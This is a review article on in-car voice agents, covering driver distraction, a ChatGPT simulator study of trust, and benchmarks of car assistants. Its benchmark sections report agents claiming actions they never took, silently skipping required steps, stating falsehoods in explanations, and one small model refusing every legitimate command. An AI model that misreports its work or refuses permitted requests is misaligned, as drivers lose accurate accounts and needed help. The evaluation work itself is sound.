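NHTSA has not set limits for voice agents. It planned three sets of voluntary guidelines, covering screens and controls built into cars, portable devices, and voice. It published the first set in 2013, but Monk and colleagues report that it has yet to issue the one for voice. The agency's website does offer a research report on the subject, *Characteristics of Voice-Based Interfaces for In-Vehicle Systems*.

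Researchers therefore borrow the limits for screens, but these limits suit voice agents badly. Strayer and colleagues explain that the 12-second limit comes from the risk that society accepts when drivers tune an old-fashioned car radio. It limits how long drivers look away but not how much they have to think. In Monk's study, the memory task was the most demanding of the five activities, and drivers missed more than half the signals while doing it. It also produced the shortest average glances, so a rule based only on glance length would rank it as the safest.

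### Do slower reactions lead to crashes?

Experiments consistently find that talking makes people drive worse. *Talking on the Phone While Driving*, a review of 83 simulator studies, found this for phone calls. Monk and colleagues cite a review of experiments in which talking to a passenger slowed reactions about as much as talking on the phone.

Naturalistic studies use cameras and sensors in people's cars to record their everyday driving. According to Monk and colleagues, however, several large studies of this kind found that hands-free calls did not increase the risk of a crash or near-crash. Much of their case that Gemini is acceptable depends on these findings.

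The conflict has several possible explanations. Drivers may compensate by slowing down, leaving a bigger gap to the car ahead or falling silent at a difficult junction. They may also save their calls for quiet stretches of road, whereas experimenters usually tell them when to talk. On a long, dull drive, conversation may help keep them awake. All of these could offset the attention that talking takes, but they would not make talking itself harmless.

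The measured risk of conversation also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose driving while talking is 20% riskier than attentive driving, while texting and similar activities triple the risk. If drivers spend a tenth of the rest of their time on such activities, their average risk when not talking is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 times that of attentive driving. Comparing talking with all other driving, including distracted driving, would then show no added risk.

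*The Effects of Cognitive Executive Load on Driving Crashes and Near-Crashes*, however, found that mentally demanding tasks raised the odds of a crash or near-crash among young drivers, particularly when they did two such tasks at once. *Talking-associated cognitive loads degrade the quality of gaze behavior* cites an older estimate that using a phone makes a crash four times as likely, and reports that the risk seems similar for handheld and hands-free phones. The naturalistic studies provide better evidence and suggest that hands-free calls are less dangerous than that estimate, but they don't show that calls are safe for everyone.

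Findings about phone calls may also not apply to voice agents. A driver might phone a friend on an empty motorway but ask an agent for help when lost in a busy city. If people use agents at more difficult moments, talking to one could be riskier than a phone call even if both take the same amount of attention. Monk's study couldn't test this, because the researchers chose when drivers talked.

### Steadier steering and slower braking

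In *Effects of cognitive load on driving performance*, Engstrom, Markkula and Victor (2017) propose that mental load impairs the parts of driving that need deliberate thought but not the automatic parts. They call this the cognitive control hypothesis. A task becomes automatic through long practice, provided that the same situation always calls for the same response. Keeping to a lane on a calm day is automatic, but deciding whether a gap in traffic is big enough is less so because the right answer changes each time. Engstrom and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found that most results fitted this pattern. Mental load sometimes even improved performance on automatic tasks.

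Steering is the best-known case. *Hierarchical control and driving* (Medeiros-Ward, Cooper and Strayer, 2014) reports that a mental task made drivers' lane position steadier when there was no wind, but less steady in gusty wind, which made steering less predictable. *Cognitive Driver Distraction Improves Straight Lane Keeping* (Boer, Spyridakos and Markkula, 2016) describes drivers who kept their lane better than usual during a mental task but worse than usual during a visual one.

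Researchers have not agreed on why mental load makes lane keeping steadier. In *Lane keeping under cognitive load*, drivers doing a memory task kept a steadier position even in a crosswind, and their steering followed the wind more closely. This is hard to explain if mental load does not affect automatic steering. The paper suggests that drivers focus on steering and neglect other parts of driving because they know they are distracted. Markkula and Engström (2017), in *Simulating effects of arousal on lane keeping*, consider whether mental load is the opposite of drowsiness, which makes steering less steady.

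Braking tests can reveal effects of mental load that measures of lane deviation miss. *Simulating the effect of cognitive load on braking responses* (Engström, Markkula and colleagues, 2018) combined results from earlier experiments in which the car ahead braked. Mental load delayed braking more when the gap between the cars was longer. With a one-second gap, the paper's formulas give average response times of 0.73 seconds without a mental task and 0.77 seconds with one. With a two-second gap, the times are 1.18 and 1.65 seconds. At 85 km/h, a car travels about 11 metres further in that extra half-second before the driver brakes.

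Engström and colleagues attribute this to the cues drivers respond to. Brake lights don't always mean that the driver behind has to brake, so responding to them takes thought. Distracted drivers tend to wait until the car ahead is visibly getting bigger, a cue that makes people brake almost automatically. When the gap is short, the car soon looks bigger, so distraction delays braking only a little. Engström and colleagues knew of no realistic experiment in which mental load delayed braking for an object unexpectedly rushing towards the driver. In one experiment they review, a mental task slowed responses in the Detection Response Task but not responses to pedestrians who suddenly appeared.

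Mental load therefore slows reactions to unexpected events mainly when drivers have to interpret a signal or think ahead. The missed buzzes in Monk's study don't show that drivers would have braked late for a child in the road.

Thinking ahead still matters, because it gives drivers more time. Engström and colleagues describe a simulator experiment with an obstacle hidden behind a bend. A mental task slowed the reactions of drivers who had passed a warning sign but not of those who had no warning, so distracted drivers lost some of the sign's benefit. Drivers also have to interpret a spoken hazard warning, so an agent that keeps them deep in conversation might make its own warnings less useful. The experiment used a road sign, so researchers would need to test this with spoken warnings.

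Steadier steering does not prove that driving is safer. Researchers who find it, as some did with a ChatGPT-based agent in a simulator, also need to check how drivers respond to signs, brake lights and other traffic.

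## How do scripted and generative agents compare?

In the most direct comparison so far, a driving simulator experiment, people drove more steadily with a generative agent than with a scripted agent or no agent. They felt more affective trust in the generative agent than in the scripted one, but about the same cognitive trust. But only the generative agent could hold a conversation, so the experiment can't show whether drivers respond differently to generated words than to prewritten ones.

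### The ChatGPT experiment

Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT on the Road*, tested 40 drivers with an average age of 24. Each person drove a simulator manually three times, for about 15 minutes each, once with no agent, once with a scripted agent and once with an agent that ran on ChatGPT. The order varied from person to person. The ChatGPT agent used GPT-4 as it was in spring 2024, so it is much older than the agents now in new cars.

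All three routes were straight, and drivers could change lanes where there was more than one. Bond and colleagues asked them to stay between 60 and 80 km/h. Each route had four events that might startle or annoy a driver. On one route, a child crossed the road unexpectedly, the car in front failed to move at a green light, a driver behind honked aggressively, and a car ahead braked suddenly. Events on the other routes included a dog in the road, a car that cut in, and a motorcycle that sped past very close.

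After each event, a hidden operator made the agent speak a prewritten line of sympathy. When the car behind honked, for example, the line began, "Jeez, why is the driver honking and following us closely?" Both agents used the same lines and synthetic female voice.

The scripted agent could not respond to anything drivers said. The ChatGPT agent, called CARA, composed its own replies and could hold a conversation of many turns. It introduced itself at the start of the drive, and drivers could then talk to it at any time by saying "Hey, CARA", though they did not have to. Apart from its introduction and the sympathetic lines, it stayed silent until a driver spoke to it.

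After driving with each agent, people rated it on several questionnaires, including McAllister's scales for cognitive and affective trust. At the end, they ranked the three conditions.

| | No agent | Scripted agent | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane deviation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Variation in forward acceleration and braking | 4.30 | 4.13 | 3.66 |
| Variation in sideways acceleration | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
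| Cognitive trust | – | 4.64 | 4.82 |
| Affective trust | – | 2.63 | 3.77 |
| Drivers who liked it best (of 39) | 12 | 2 | 25 |

People drove significantly more steadily on all three measures with the ChatGPT agent than in either of the other conditions. Bond and colleagues do not give units, but lane deviation is presumably in metres, which would make the difference about 4 centimetres. If the acceleration figures are in metres per second squared, driving was very jerky in every condition. The typical variation was around half the deceleration of an emergency stop on a dry road, which is about 8, so drivers may have found the simulator's pedals hard to control.

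Chance is unlikely to explain the driving results. Bond and colleagues calculated the average, maximum and standard deviation of each of seven measures, and about one of these 21 figures would probably reach significance by chance. But all three measures in the table differed between conditions with p-values below 0.001. Variation in steering wheel force also differed overall, though no two conditions differed significantly from each other.

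The difference in affective trust is also fairly solid (p = 0.001). Drivers rated the two agents on ten scales, and only affective trust meets the threshold that a strict correction for ten tests would require (p < 0.005). Drivers also rated the ChatGPT agent as more competent (p = 0.010) and more lively (p = 0.023), but these results are less certain. The competence result is hard to reconcile with the ratings of intelligence and cognitive trust, which did not differ significantly.

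The scripted agent was a weak baseline. Only two drivers liked it best, and 12 preferred no agent. A voice that comments on every annoyance but can't process a reply may be irritating, so part of the gap in affective trust may reflect dislike of the scripted agent. If Bond and colleagues used the usual seven-point version of McAllister's scale, even the ChatGPT agent's score of 3.77 was slightly below the midpoint.

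### What the experiment compared

The operator played the same lines about events on the road for both agents, but drivers could talk to only one of them. The experiment therefore compared one-way speech with the option of conversation, not prewritten words with generated ones.

To separate the effect of conversation from the effect of where the words come from, researchers would need two more agents: one that uses a language model to compose its comments on the road but doesn't take replies, and one that holds a conversation using replies people had written in advance. If drivers felt equally close to both agents that could converse, and less close to both that couldn't, closeness would depend on the conversation rather than the source of the words. Bond and colleagues mention two earlier experiments in which a language model composed messages for people in a simulator, but neither allowed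 a real conversation.

Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, explain why such comparisons are difficult, drawing on four of their own laboratory studies of conversational car assistants and image generators. A generative system can answer the same request differently each time, so two people in the same condition may have different experiences. Researchers can prepare the answers in advance or have a person imitate the system, but then they are no longer testing the generative system itself. A person imitating the system may also know less about the subject than the software would.

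Bond and colleagues had the operator play fixed lines because they were not sure that GPT-4 would react to each event in the same way for every driver, even with its randomness at the lowest setting. This made the two agents easier to compare, but it also removed the chance to test prewritten comments directly against generated ones at those moments.

### Did drivers overtrust the ChatGPT agent?

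Bond and colleagues report that the ChatGPT agent failed to deal adequately with about 35% of drivers' requests. The internet connection dropped at times, the agent misheard people or took too long to reply, and it had little connection to the navigation and entertainment systems. Yet drivers had no less cognitive trust in it than in the scripted agent. This looks like overtrust, since cognitive trust is supposed to follow from competence and dependability.

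The scripted agent took no requests, so it could not fail at them. Drivers rated it on four remarks made over 15 minutes. The ChatGPT agent took requests but failed at a third of them, so it is not obvious which agent deserves the higher rating. Drivers may have credited the ChatGPT agent for the requests it handled and marked it down for the ones it didn't, leaving its score about the same as the scripted agent's.

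The ratings are also too imprecise to rule out that drivers trusted the ChatGPT agent slightly less than the scripted one. If we treat the two sets of ratings as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in cognitive trust runs from about 0.4 points in favour of the scripted agent to about 0.8 points in favour of the ChatGPT agent.

An inadequate response also differs from a false one, which is harder to notice. Bond and colleagues do not report how many failures were of each kind.

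Bond and colleagues counted 251 remarks and requests from drivers, excluding replies to the sympathetic lines. The largest group, 78, consisted of miscellaneous questions, such as what degree an astronaut needs. Another 63 concerned the drive itself, such as the speed limit, the traffic ahead or whether to go around some people in the road. Ten were requests to play music or operate something in the car. The agent was poorly equipped to handle these last two groups, which make up 29% of the total, so they could account for most of the failures. If so, a driver might sensibly have trusted the agent about astronauts but not about traffic, and a single rating of cognitive trust would not show the difference.

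The hidden operator may have made it harder for drivers to work out that the ChatGPT agent had no camera and could not see the simulated road. Because the operator was watching the road for it, the agent seemed to notice every honking car and every dog. A driver could reasonably conclude that it could see, and then ask it whether there was room to overtake. If drivers did overtrust the agent, its well-timed sympathetic remarks may be one reason.

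Nobody measured what drivers did after asking those questions, so it is unclear whether they overtrusted the agent. In 19 cases, drivers asked for guidance, such as whether to overtake or honk. Researchers could have checked each answer against the simulated road and recorded whether the driver followed it. Drivers who followed wrong advice as readily as right advice would have been overtrusting the agent, but those who asked out of curiosity and then made up their own minds would not, regardless of their questionnaire answers.

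The 35% figure also doesn't indicate how often current agents fail, because it comes from a 2024 phone app that the researchers adapted for a simulator. Park and colleagues recommend recording delays and false statements during a study so researchers can tell whether people are reacting to the language model, the microphone or the design of the conversation. In Bond's experiment, drivers who found the agent unreliable may have been reacting to problems with the internet connection.

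### Testing the agent, or ignoring it

In 11 cases, some drivers tested the agent's competence with questions such as "what's 2 plus 2?" or how many seconds there are in an hour. Bond and colleagues suggest that these drivers were sceptical and wanted proof that the agent was more than a novelty. They add that natural conversation alone does not seem enough to earn drivers' trust.

Testing an agent is a sensible way to calibrate trust only if the test resembles the task. An agent that can add 2 and 2 may still be unable to give the speed limit. These drivers asked questions they already knew the answers to, so they could easily check the replies but learned nothing about how the agent would handle questions they couldn't check. A driver who wanted to find out whether the agent could see the road would have done better to ask it the colour of the car in front.

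A few drivers chose not to talk to the ChatGPT agent. Apart from its introduction, they heard much the same from it as from the scripted agent, but its results still include them. If conversation made drivers steadier, including these drivers would make the benefit look smaller than it was for those who did talk.

If the drivers who stayed silent were just as steady with the ChatGPT agent as those who chatted, conversation would not explain the steadier driving. Bond and colleagues do not report this comparison, and it would have been weak evidence because only a few drivers stayed silent. Drivers who choose not to talk may also differ in other ways, such as being more cautious.

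### Why was the driving steadier?

Bond and colleagues had expected that conversation might distract drivers, so the steadier driving surprised them. They suggest that drivers chose quiet moments to talk, because the agent waited for them to speak to it. This could well explain why the conversation did no visible harm. But avoiding distraction should only make people drive as steadily as they did in silence, so something else is needed to explain why they drove more steadily.

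One possible explanation is mental load, which can steady steering on a straight, undemanding road. But drivers probably did not talk long enough for this to be the whole explanation. The 251 remarks and requests average about six per driver. If each led to a 35-second exchange, the average for single questions to Gemini in the experiment by Monk and colleagues, drivers would have been talking for about a quarter of the drive. Even if they had held a perfectly constant position during that quarter, lane deviation over the whole drive would have fallen only from 0.25 to about 0.22. This estimate is rough, because some conversations ran longer and load can linger after a conversation ends, but it suggests that people also drove more steadily when they were not talking.

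Greater alertness could have that effect, since it would outlast the conversation. *ChatGPT on the Road* cites an experiment in which drivers who were tired after a long drive kept their lane better when they had a verbal task. Researchers have also started to test generative agents as a way to keep drivers alert. In *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (Cockram, Li and colleagues, 2025), 40 people rode in an automated car on a closed track with a safety driver beside them. They watched videos for 35 minutes and then went round the track repeatedly with nothing to do. Near the end, a ChatGPT-based agent talked with 25 of them for two minutes about what they could see around them. The other 15 had no conversation.

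People rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9. The average fell from 4.5 to 3.4 with the conversation and rose from 4.1 to 4.7 without it. These changes differed significantly (p = 0.006). The ratings came soon after the conversation, so they don't show how long the effect lasted, and people who had just talked to an agent may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. Their behaviour gives the ratings some support. Fidgeting, which Cockram and colleagues took as a sign of boredom, became less frequent, although some yawning continued.

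Reducing drivers' sleepiness does not seem to require a generative agent. Cockram and colleagues describe an earlier simulator experiment in which an agent played recorded messages every three minutes during a 30-minute automated drive. With the agent, people were less sleepy than without it, and none had microsleeps. *Stimulating Conversation*, by Large, Burnett and colleagues, also starts from the idea that conversation in general counteracts this kind of fatigue.

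Alertness is a less obvious explanation for Bond's results than for Cockram's. Bond's drivers did the steering themselves, each drive lasted only 15 minutes, and something startling happened every few minutes. The scripted agent also spoke about once every four minutes, nearly as often as the recorded agent in the earlier experiment, but lane deviation was the same with it as with silence, so if the drivers were drowsy, its remarks did not help.

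On the mood questionnaire's positive scale, which includes how alert and attentive people feel, drivers scored 27.3 with the ChatGPT agent, 24.5 with the scripted agent and 23.8 with no agent. These differences suggest greater alertness with the ChatGPT agent, but they were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Negative mood was almost identical in all three conditions, so there is no sign that people drove more smoothly because the conversation had calmed them.

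Novelty may also have played a part. None of the drivers had used ChatGPT's voice feature while driving before. A new gadget can hold people's interest, and drivers may take extra care while trying one out. Either effect would probably fade after a few weeks of commuting. Novelty could also have raised affective trust and made more drivers pick the ChatGPT agent as their favourite. Bond and colleagues raise this possibility and call for longer studies.

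A simpler possible explanation is that drivers with a conversation partner were content to stay behind a slow car, since they could change lanes when they liked. Fewer lane changes would mean less sideways acceleration, less speeding up and slowing down, and probably a lower lane deviation, even if drivers were no better at keeping to their lane. Bond and colleagues do not report how often people changed lanes, so the experiment does not rule this out.

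The routes might also have affected the results. Only one had a car ahead that braked suddenly, which would make anyone's acceleration more variable. Bond and colleagues varied the order of the conditions but do not say whether each agent appeared equally often on each route. If the ChatGPT agent appeared less often on the route with the sudden braking, driving would have looked smoother with it for that reason alone.

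Researchers could narrow down these explanations by aligning the recordings of what people said with the driving data, which the simulator logged 100 times a second. If mental load was responsible, driving should have been steadiest during conversations and shortly afterwards. If alertness was responsible, the improvement should have continued between conversations and been greatest late in the drive. If novelty was responsible, the improvement should shrink over repeated drives.

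It is also unclear whether the steadier driving was safer, because less variation in braking could mean drivers saw the child early and slowed gently, or that they hardly braked at all. Bond and colleagues do not report how quickly drivers braked for the hazards, how close they got or whether anyone crashed.

### Other comparisons

No other team appears to have repeated Bond's experiment as of late 2026. The few other comparisons involving generative agents in cars are small and use self-driving cars, so they provide evidence about how people respond to the agent but little about how it affects their own driving.

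In *Exploring Passenger-Automated Vehicle Negotiation Utilizing Large Language Models for Natural Interaction*, Stampf, Colley and colleagues (2024) compared fixed warnings with generated dialogue. In virtual reality, 14 people played passengers hurrying to collect a birthday cake in an automated car that refused to break the speed limit. Some heard fixed warnings when they asked the car to go faster. The others could argue with a GPT-4 Turbo agent instructed to use tactics such as distracting them or appealing to social norms.

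People preferred the dialogue, but they often tried to outsmart the agent and get it to speed. Fixed warnings avoid this problem because people cannot argue with them. A driver who enjoys the argument may like the agent more without being more willing to accept its answer. However, with about seven people in each group, the experiment could detect only very large differences. It also shares a limitation with Bond's, since only the agent with generated words could converse.

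*ELI* (Vasquez, Negroni and colleagues, 2026) compared a generative voice agent with no voice at all. Twenty-eight people rode in a simulated automated car, once with a nonverbal takeover request and once with the agent, also called ELI, which explained what the car planned to do and let them agree, object or suggest something else. Any difference could therefore come from the voice, the explanations, the chance to reply or the language model.

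People rated both systems on four questions related to trust. ELI scored higher on all four, but the difference was significant only for how consistent and predictable the system seemed (4.9 compared with 4.1, p = 0.022). That difference would not remain significant after a strict correction for four tests.

ELI also made some false statements. In 17 of its 214 spoken explanations (about 8%), it contradicted the driving system's message or added something that wasn't in it. For example, it sometimes blamed a nearby vehicle when the driving system had reported only that a lane change was not possible. As with the ChatGPT agent, people rated ELI well despite its errors, and the ratings can't show whether they noticed them.

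Vasquez and colleagues conclude that ELI increased trust without causing overtrust. Their main evidence is that ten participants wrote that they had confidence in it but were aware of its limits. The participants' behavior is harder to interpret. They let 71% of proposed lane changes go ahead without replying, which could mean that they had checked the road and agreed, or that they had stopped checking. The researchers did not test whether participants would object to a wrong proposal.

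The car also left its lane less often with ELI. On the city route, it left its lane four times as often with the nonverbal request. But people took the wheel more often with the nonverbal request, so they did more of the driving themselves. The difference may be only because the automated system kept to its lane better than people who had just taken over from it.

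## How can drivers tell when a generative agent is wrong?

Drivers can match their trust to an agent's reliability only if they notice when it is wrong. A scripted agent's failures are often obvious and tend to repeat, so drivers can learn from them. A generative agent can give a false answer as fluently as a true one, and may answer the same question correctly the next day.

### What drivers learn from failures

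If a scripted agent fails three times in a row to understand a request to warm the seat, the driver can conclude that it has no such command. That conclusion will probably hold until the next software update. Scripted agents can also state false facts, such as the wrong traffic reports in the Seattle experiment. But a navigation system with an old map gives the same wrong instruction at the same junction every day, so the driver learns to ignore it there and can keep trusting it elsewhere.

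A generative agent accepts almost any wording, so drivers can't tell what it can do from which requests it understands. It may understand that the windscreen is foggy but have no way to control the fan. A single answer may also depend on several sources. CARIAD's *ai that assists*, a page from Volkswagen's software company, gives the example of a driver who asks, "Do I need an umbrella today?" The software splits the question into separate tasks and collects information from sources such as the route planner. If the agent says no and it rains, the driver can't tell whether the forecast was wrong or the agent checked the wrong town.

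False answers also sound normal. *CarExpert* (2023) describes an early assistant that drew its answers from documents about the car. When asked how to get out while driving on the highway, it replied that you can do so "by pressing the button". Most drivers would know not to do this, but they might not notice an equally confident mistake about tyre pressure. Bond and colleagues' ChatGPT agent handled about 35% of requests inadequately, and they warn that a plausible false answer could distract drivers or lead them to do something unsafe.

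### A question about the speed limit

Suppose a lorry hides a speed limit sign, so the driver asks the agent for the limit. The council has recently lowered it from 100 km/h to 80, but the car's map still lists 100. A scripted agent reads out the figure from the map. The next day the driver sees the sign, hears "100" again, and learns that the map is out of date on this stretch.

A generative agent might also answer "The limit here is 100 km/h", but for any of several reasons. It may have read the old map, confused the road with a faster one alongside, or had no access to speed limits and guessed a figure typical for such a road. A driver who knew that the map was old would be wary only on roads that had changed, while one who knew that the agent was guessing would ignore every speed limit it gave. But the answer sounds the same in both cases. If the agent looks up the limit on some days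 and guesses on others, the driver may hear the correct figure the next day and assume that they misheard the first one.

A driver hears a voice agent's answer once and can't safely check it on a phone, whereas someone using a chatbot at a desk can reread the answer and look it up elsewhere. If the agent overstates the speed limit and the next sign is two kilometres away, a driver going 100 km/h will be speeding for 72 seconds before reaching it.

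Errors that drivers never discover make an agent seem more accurate than it is. Suppose an agent doesn't have the right answer to 10 of 100 questions about speed limits. If it says so each time, the driver sees it succeed 90 times. If it gives a false figure each time and the driver discovers only three, it seems to have been right 97 times. A driver whose trust matches the agent's apparent accuracy will then overtrust it by seven percentage points.

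### How often do in-car agents fail?

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests whether in-car agents admit what they can't do. A language model plays the driver and exchanges text messages with the agent, which has 58 functions, such as setting a route or opening a window. The agent must also follow 19 rules, such as asking for confirmation before it sends an email. Of the 240 tasks, 100 are ordinary requests and 50 are ambiguous ones. In the other 90, the researchers removed a function, a setting or a piece of data that the agent needs. For example, if the driver asks for a route to Paris and the agent has no route search, it should say that it can't look up routes, and it fails if it invents one.

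The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed correctly in all three attempts. The figures for GPT-5.5 come from *TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested this later model on CAR-bench's public tasks.

| Model | Ordinary requests | Missing function or data | Ambiguous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 48% | 32% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 60% | 36% |
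| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 57% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 48% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 74% | 39% |

Even GPT-5.5 failed at least once on about a quarter of the tasks with something missing. Not all such failures are false claims, because an agent can also fail by breaking a rule. The simulated driver also makes mistakes, which were the only cause of failure in eight of the 90 tasks when Kirmayr, Stappen and André checked five attempts by GPT-5 at each task.

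Agents also handled the same task differently from one attempt to the next. GPT-5 succeeded at least once on 34 of the 50 ambiguous requests, but every time on only 18. Some of this variation may come from the simulated driver, but it suggests that a driver who sees a request work once has learned little about whether it will work again.

The more capable model's failures may also have been harder to notice. When something was missing, GPT-4.1 often reported actions it had not taken, which made up about 40% of the failures the researchers examined. GPT-5 more often did not mention a step it had skipped (about 70%), such as checking the weather before opening the sunroof. A driver can see that a sunroof is still shut after the agent reports opening it, but cannot see that the agent skipped the weather check.

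Wu and colleagues describe a similar case with GPT-5.5. The simulated driver's windows were fogging up, and the driver asked for the front defrost. The fan was at zero, and the rules required the agent to raise it to level 2, but the researchers had removed the fan control. The agent switched on the defrost and the air conditioning and reported that the defrost was on. A real driver might have waited for the windscreen to clear when it was not going to.

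*Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (Negi, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) tested a carmaker's prototype with six language models. One model played the driver for up to ten turns, and another judged the conversations. On a sample of the conversations, the judge's verdicts closely matched those of 12 people. With ordinary requests, 19.2% of 5,655 conversations failed. When the simulated driver tried to cause errors, for example by adding conditions one at a time or planning several stops, 82.7% of 2,895 conversations failed. Real drivers rarely try to confuse an agent, so the 19.2% rate is a better guide to everyday use.

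An ordinary conversation could pass and still contain an error, because the score averaged several qualities. The agent missed at least one of the driver's conditions in 44.4% of ordinary conversations. In an example from Negi and colleagues, a driver in Munich asks to avoid motorways, and the agent offers a route "avoiding highways and tolls" that uses the A9, a motorway. A local would notice the mistake at once, but a visitor might not notice it until they reached the slip road.

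Agents did better in *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether language models carry out commands only when they should. In each of 202 written scenarios, the model chose one of seven responses, such as carrying out the command, refusing it or asking for confirmation. Three commercial models chose the response that the researchers considered right in 83% to 89% of scenarios. They identified a missing function in 25 or 26 of 28 cases, and wrongly carried out a command in only two or three of the 161 scenarios that called for a different response. However, the models were given a list of the available functions and only had to pick a response, which is easier than detecting partway through a task that something is missing, as CAR-bench requires.

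*LoCar* (2026) compared ten models on navigation and questions about the car. Most kept track of what the driver had said earlier, but they varied much more in how well they asked for clarification when they needed it. Agents can also leave out important warnings, and a driver has little chance of noticing that one is missing. In *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026), four programs searched for questions that made owner's-manual assistants fail, including questions related to a warning about fitting a child seat.

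None of these tests measured a product on sale, and carmakers may already be using newer models. The simulated drivers also typed their requests, so the results don't include errors from mishearing speech in a noisy cabin.

The tests also provide little evidence about false statements in open conversation. Outside cars, *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 800 answers from real chats with 25 language models and found false or inconsistent content in 31.4% of them. The rate was 60% both for questions about dates and times and for those about maths and numbers. Current models probably do better, but the result is a reason for caution because drivers often ask for closing times, distances and speed limits.

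### Does it help if the agent announces its steps?

Generative agents can take a long time to complete a request with several steps. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people prefer an agent that reports its progress or one that stays silent until it has finished. Forty-five people recruited from a car company each sat in a stationary mock-up of a car and read eight requests aloud. Four requests took 26 seconds to complete and four took 45 seconds. During half the tasks, people also had to keep a simulated car in its lane, using mouse clicks because the mock-up's steering wheel didn't work.

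One of the longer requests was to drive to a Mr Bergheim, who had emailed his address, and to plan a charging stop if the battery would fall below 10%. In one version, the agent spoke every five seconds to announce a step or a result, such as finding Lukas Bergheim in the driver's contacts, and then gave a short summary. In the other, it displayed a message saying it was planning, stayed silent for 33 seconds, and then gave all the results at once. Both versions finished at the same time and showed the same information on a screen as they spoke. Each participant used both versions, in varying order.

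With announcements, people rated their trust about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale (p = 0.042). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.60, so the true effect could be close to zero. People also rated the agent's speed about 1.2 points higher out of seven, although it took just as long.

Average task load was about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale with announcements (p = 0.034), although Kirmayr and colleagues had expected it to be higher because the agent interrupted more often. The reduction came mainly from lower frustration, and ratings of mental demand and time pressure did not differ significantly. Announcements therefore made the wait less annoying, but the experiment doesn't show that they took less attention. It also doesn't show whether they affected driving, because all the reported outcomes were ratings and clicking a mouse is much simpler than driving in traffic.

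Kirmayr and colleagues' results don't show whether calibration improved. They wrote the agent's replies in advance and describe no errors in them. They also told participants that the study was about how the agent gave feedback, not how well the AI performed. The same announcements might also raise trust in an agent that often makes mistakes. Participants rated the agent that made announcements as more reliable (p = 0.033), although both versions completed the same tasks equally well.

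Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with an agent that sometimes errs to tell whether announcements improve calibration or just raise trust. Suppose people who hear no announcements rate their trust in an accurate agent at 5.0 and in a faulty one at 4.0. If announcements change these ratings to 5.3 and 3.6, they help people tell the two agents apart. If the ratings rise to 5.3 and 4.3, announcements only make people more trusting.

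Announcements may improve the calibration of drivers' trust because they can reveal errors early. If the agent picks the wrong Mr Bergheim, the driver hears the name about 10 seconds after the request and can stop the agent before it plans the rest of the trip. With the silent version, the driver would have to wait at least 33 seconds. But drivers can only catch mistakes they recognise. They know which Mr Bergheim they want to visit, but probably not whether the battery will fall below 10%. Announcements can also be false, as some of the explanations given by the agent ELI were.

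### Spoken uncertainty

An agent could say "I think the limit is 80, but I'm not sure." This takes only a second or two and could help the driver know when to look for a sign. However, it is difficult to make the doubt an agent expresses match how likely it is to be wrong.

Suppose an agent gives 100 speed limits, 20 of them wrong, and sounds unsure about 25. If those 25 include 15 of the wrong answers, only 5 of the 75 confident answers are wrong, so a driver can reasonably rely on the confident ones. But if the agent sounds unsure at random, the 25 will include about 5 wrong answers, leaving about 15 among the 75 confident ones. Confident answers are then right about 80% of the time, the same as answers overall, so the 25 warnings don't help the driver tell which answers are wrong.

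The evidence on how well language models express uncertainty comes from settings other than driving, and it is mostly discouraging. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research in which models rarely used words such as "possibly". In one 2023 experiment, models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of the explanations' quality. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that the confidence a model expresses often doesn't match its internal confidence, which researchers can estimate from the probabilities it gives to different words. As its title suggests, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) concerns people's excessive reliance on models that sound too sure.

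Carmakers therefore shouldn't rely on a model's estimate of its own uncertainty. An agent would be safer if it expressed doubt when there was a specific reason to, such as when the car's camera and map give different speed limits.

### Answers tied to the car's data

Another remedy, often called grounding, is to make the agent take its facts from the car's own data. For the speed limit, the agent would read the value from the camera or the map, and if neither had one, it would have to say that the limit was unknown.

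In *Policy as Code*, Matveev (2026) built an agent for CAR-bench that uses ordinary software to catch missing information. If the agent tries to use a value that a function returned as "unknown", the software stops it and makes it say that the information is missing. The agent succeeded in all three attempts on 96% of the public test tasks with something missing. It may do worse on new requests, because Matveev used the public tasks while developing it.

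On 30 tasks that the organisers had kept secret, covering all kinds of request, Matveev's agent completed 60% in all three attempts, compared with 13% for the organisers' basic agent using the same language model. With only 30 tasks, the true rate for Matveev's agent could be from about 42% to 75%, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

Wu and colleagues instead gave the model written guidance drawn from its earlier successes and failures. This raised the share of secret tasks that GPT-5.6-Sol completed in all three attempts from 50% to 70%, or six more tasks. In the defrost example, GPT-5.5 with this guidance reported that it had no fan control.

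Grounding takes little of the driver's attention because most of it happens before the agent speaks, but it can add delay. Wu's guidance lengthened the median task from 21 to 26 seconds, while Matveev's agent took about 3 seconds on a faster system. A driver who hears nothing for 26 seconds may look at the screen to check whether the agent is still working.

An agent that correctly reads an outdated map will still give the wrong speed limit. It could make such errors easier to understand by naming its source, as in "The map lists 100." Those few extra words would give a driver on a newly changed road a reason to doubt the figure. Researchers would need to test whether drivers use such clues.

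### Refusing and asking first

When a generative agent says it can't do something, it shows the driver its limits as clearly as a scripted agent does when it doesn't recognise a command. A refusal is also short. But an agent that refuses too often is useless, and drivers may use the touchscreen instead, which takes their eyes off the road.

Afroze and colleagues found this problem in a small language model that could run inside a car. When they gave it only general safety advice, it never wrongly carried out a command, but it refused all 41 commands it should have carried out. With detailed rules, it refused 17 of the 41 and wrongly carried out 6 of the other 161. The larger commercial models refused at most two of the 41, so better models can avoid much of this trade-off.

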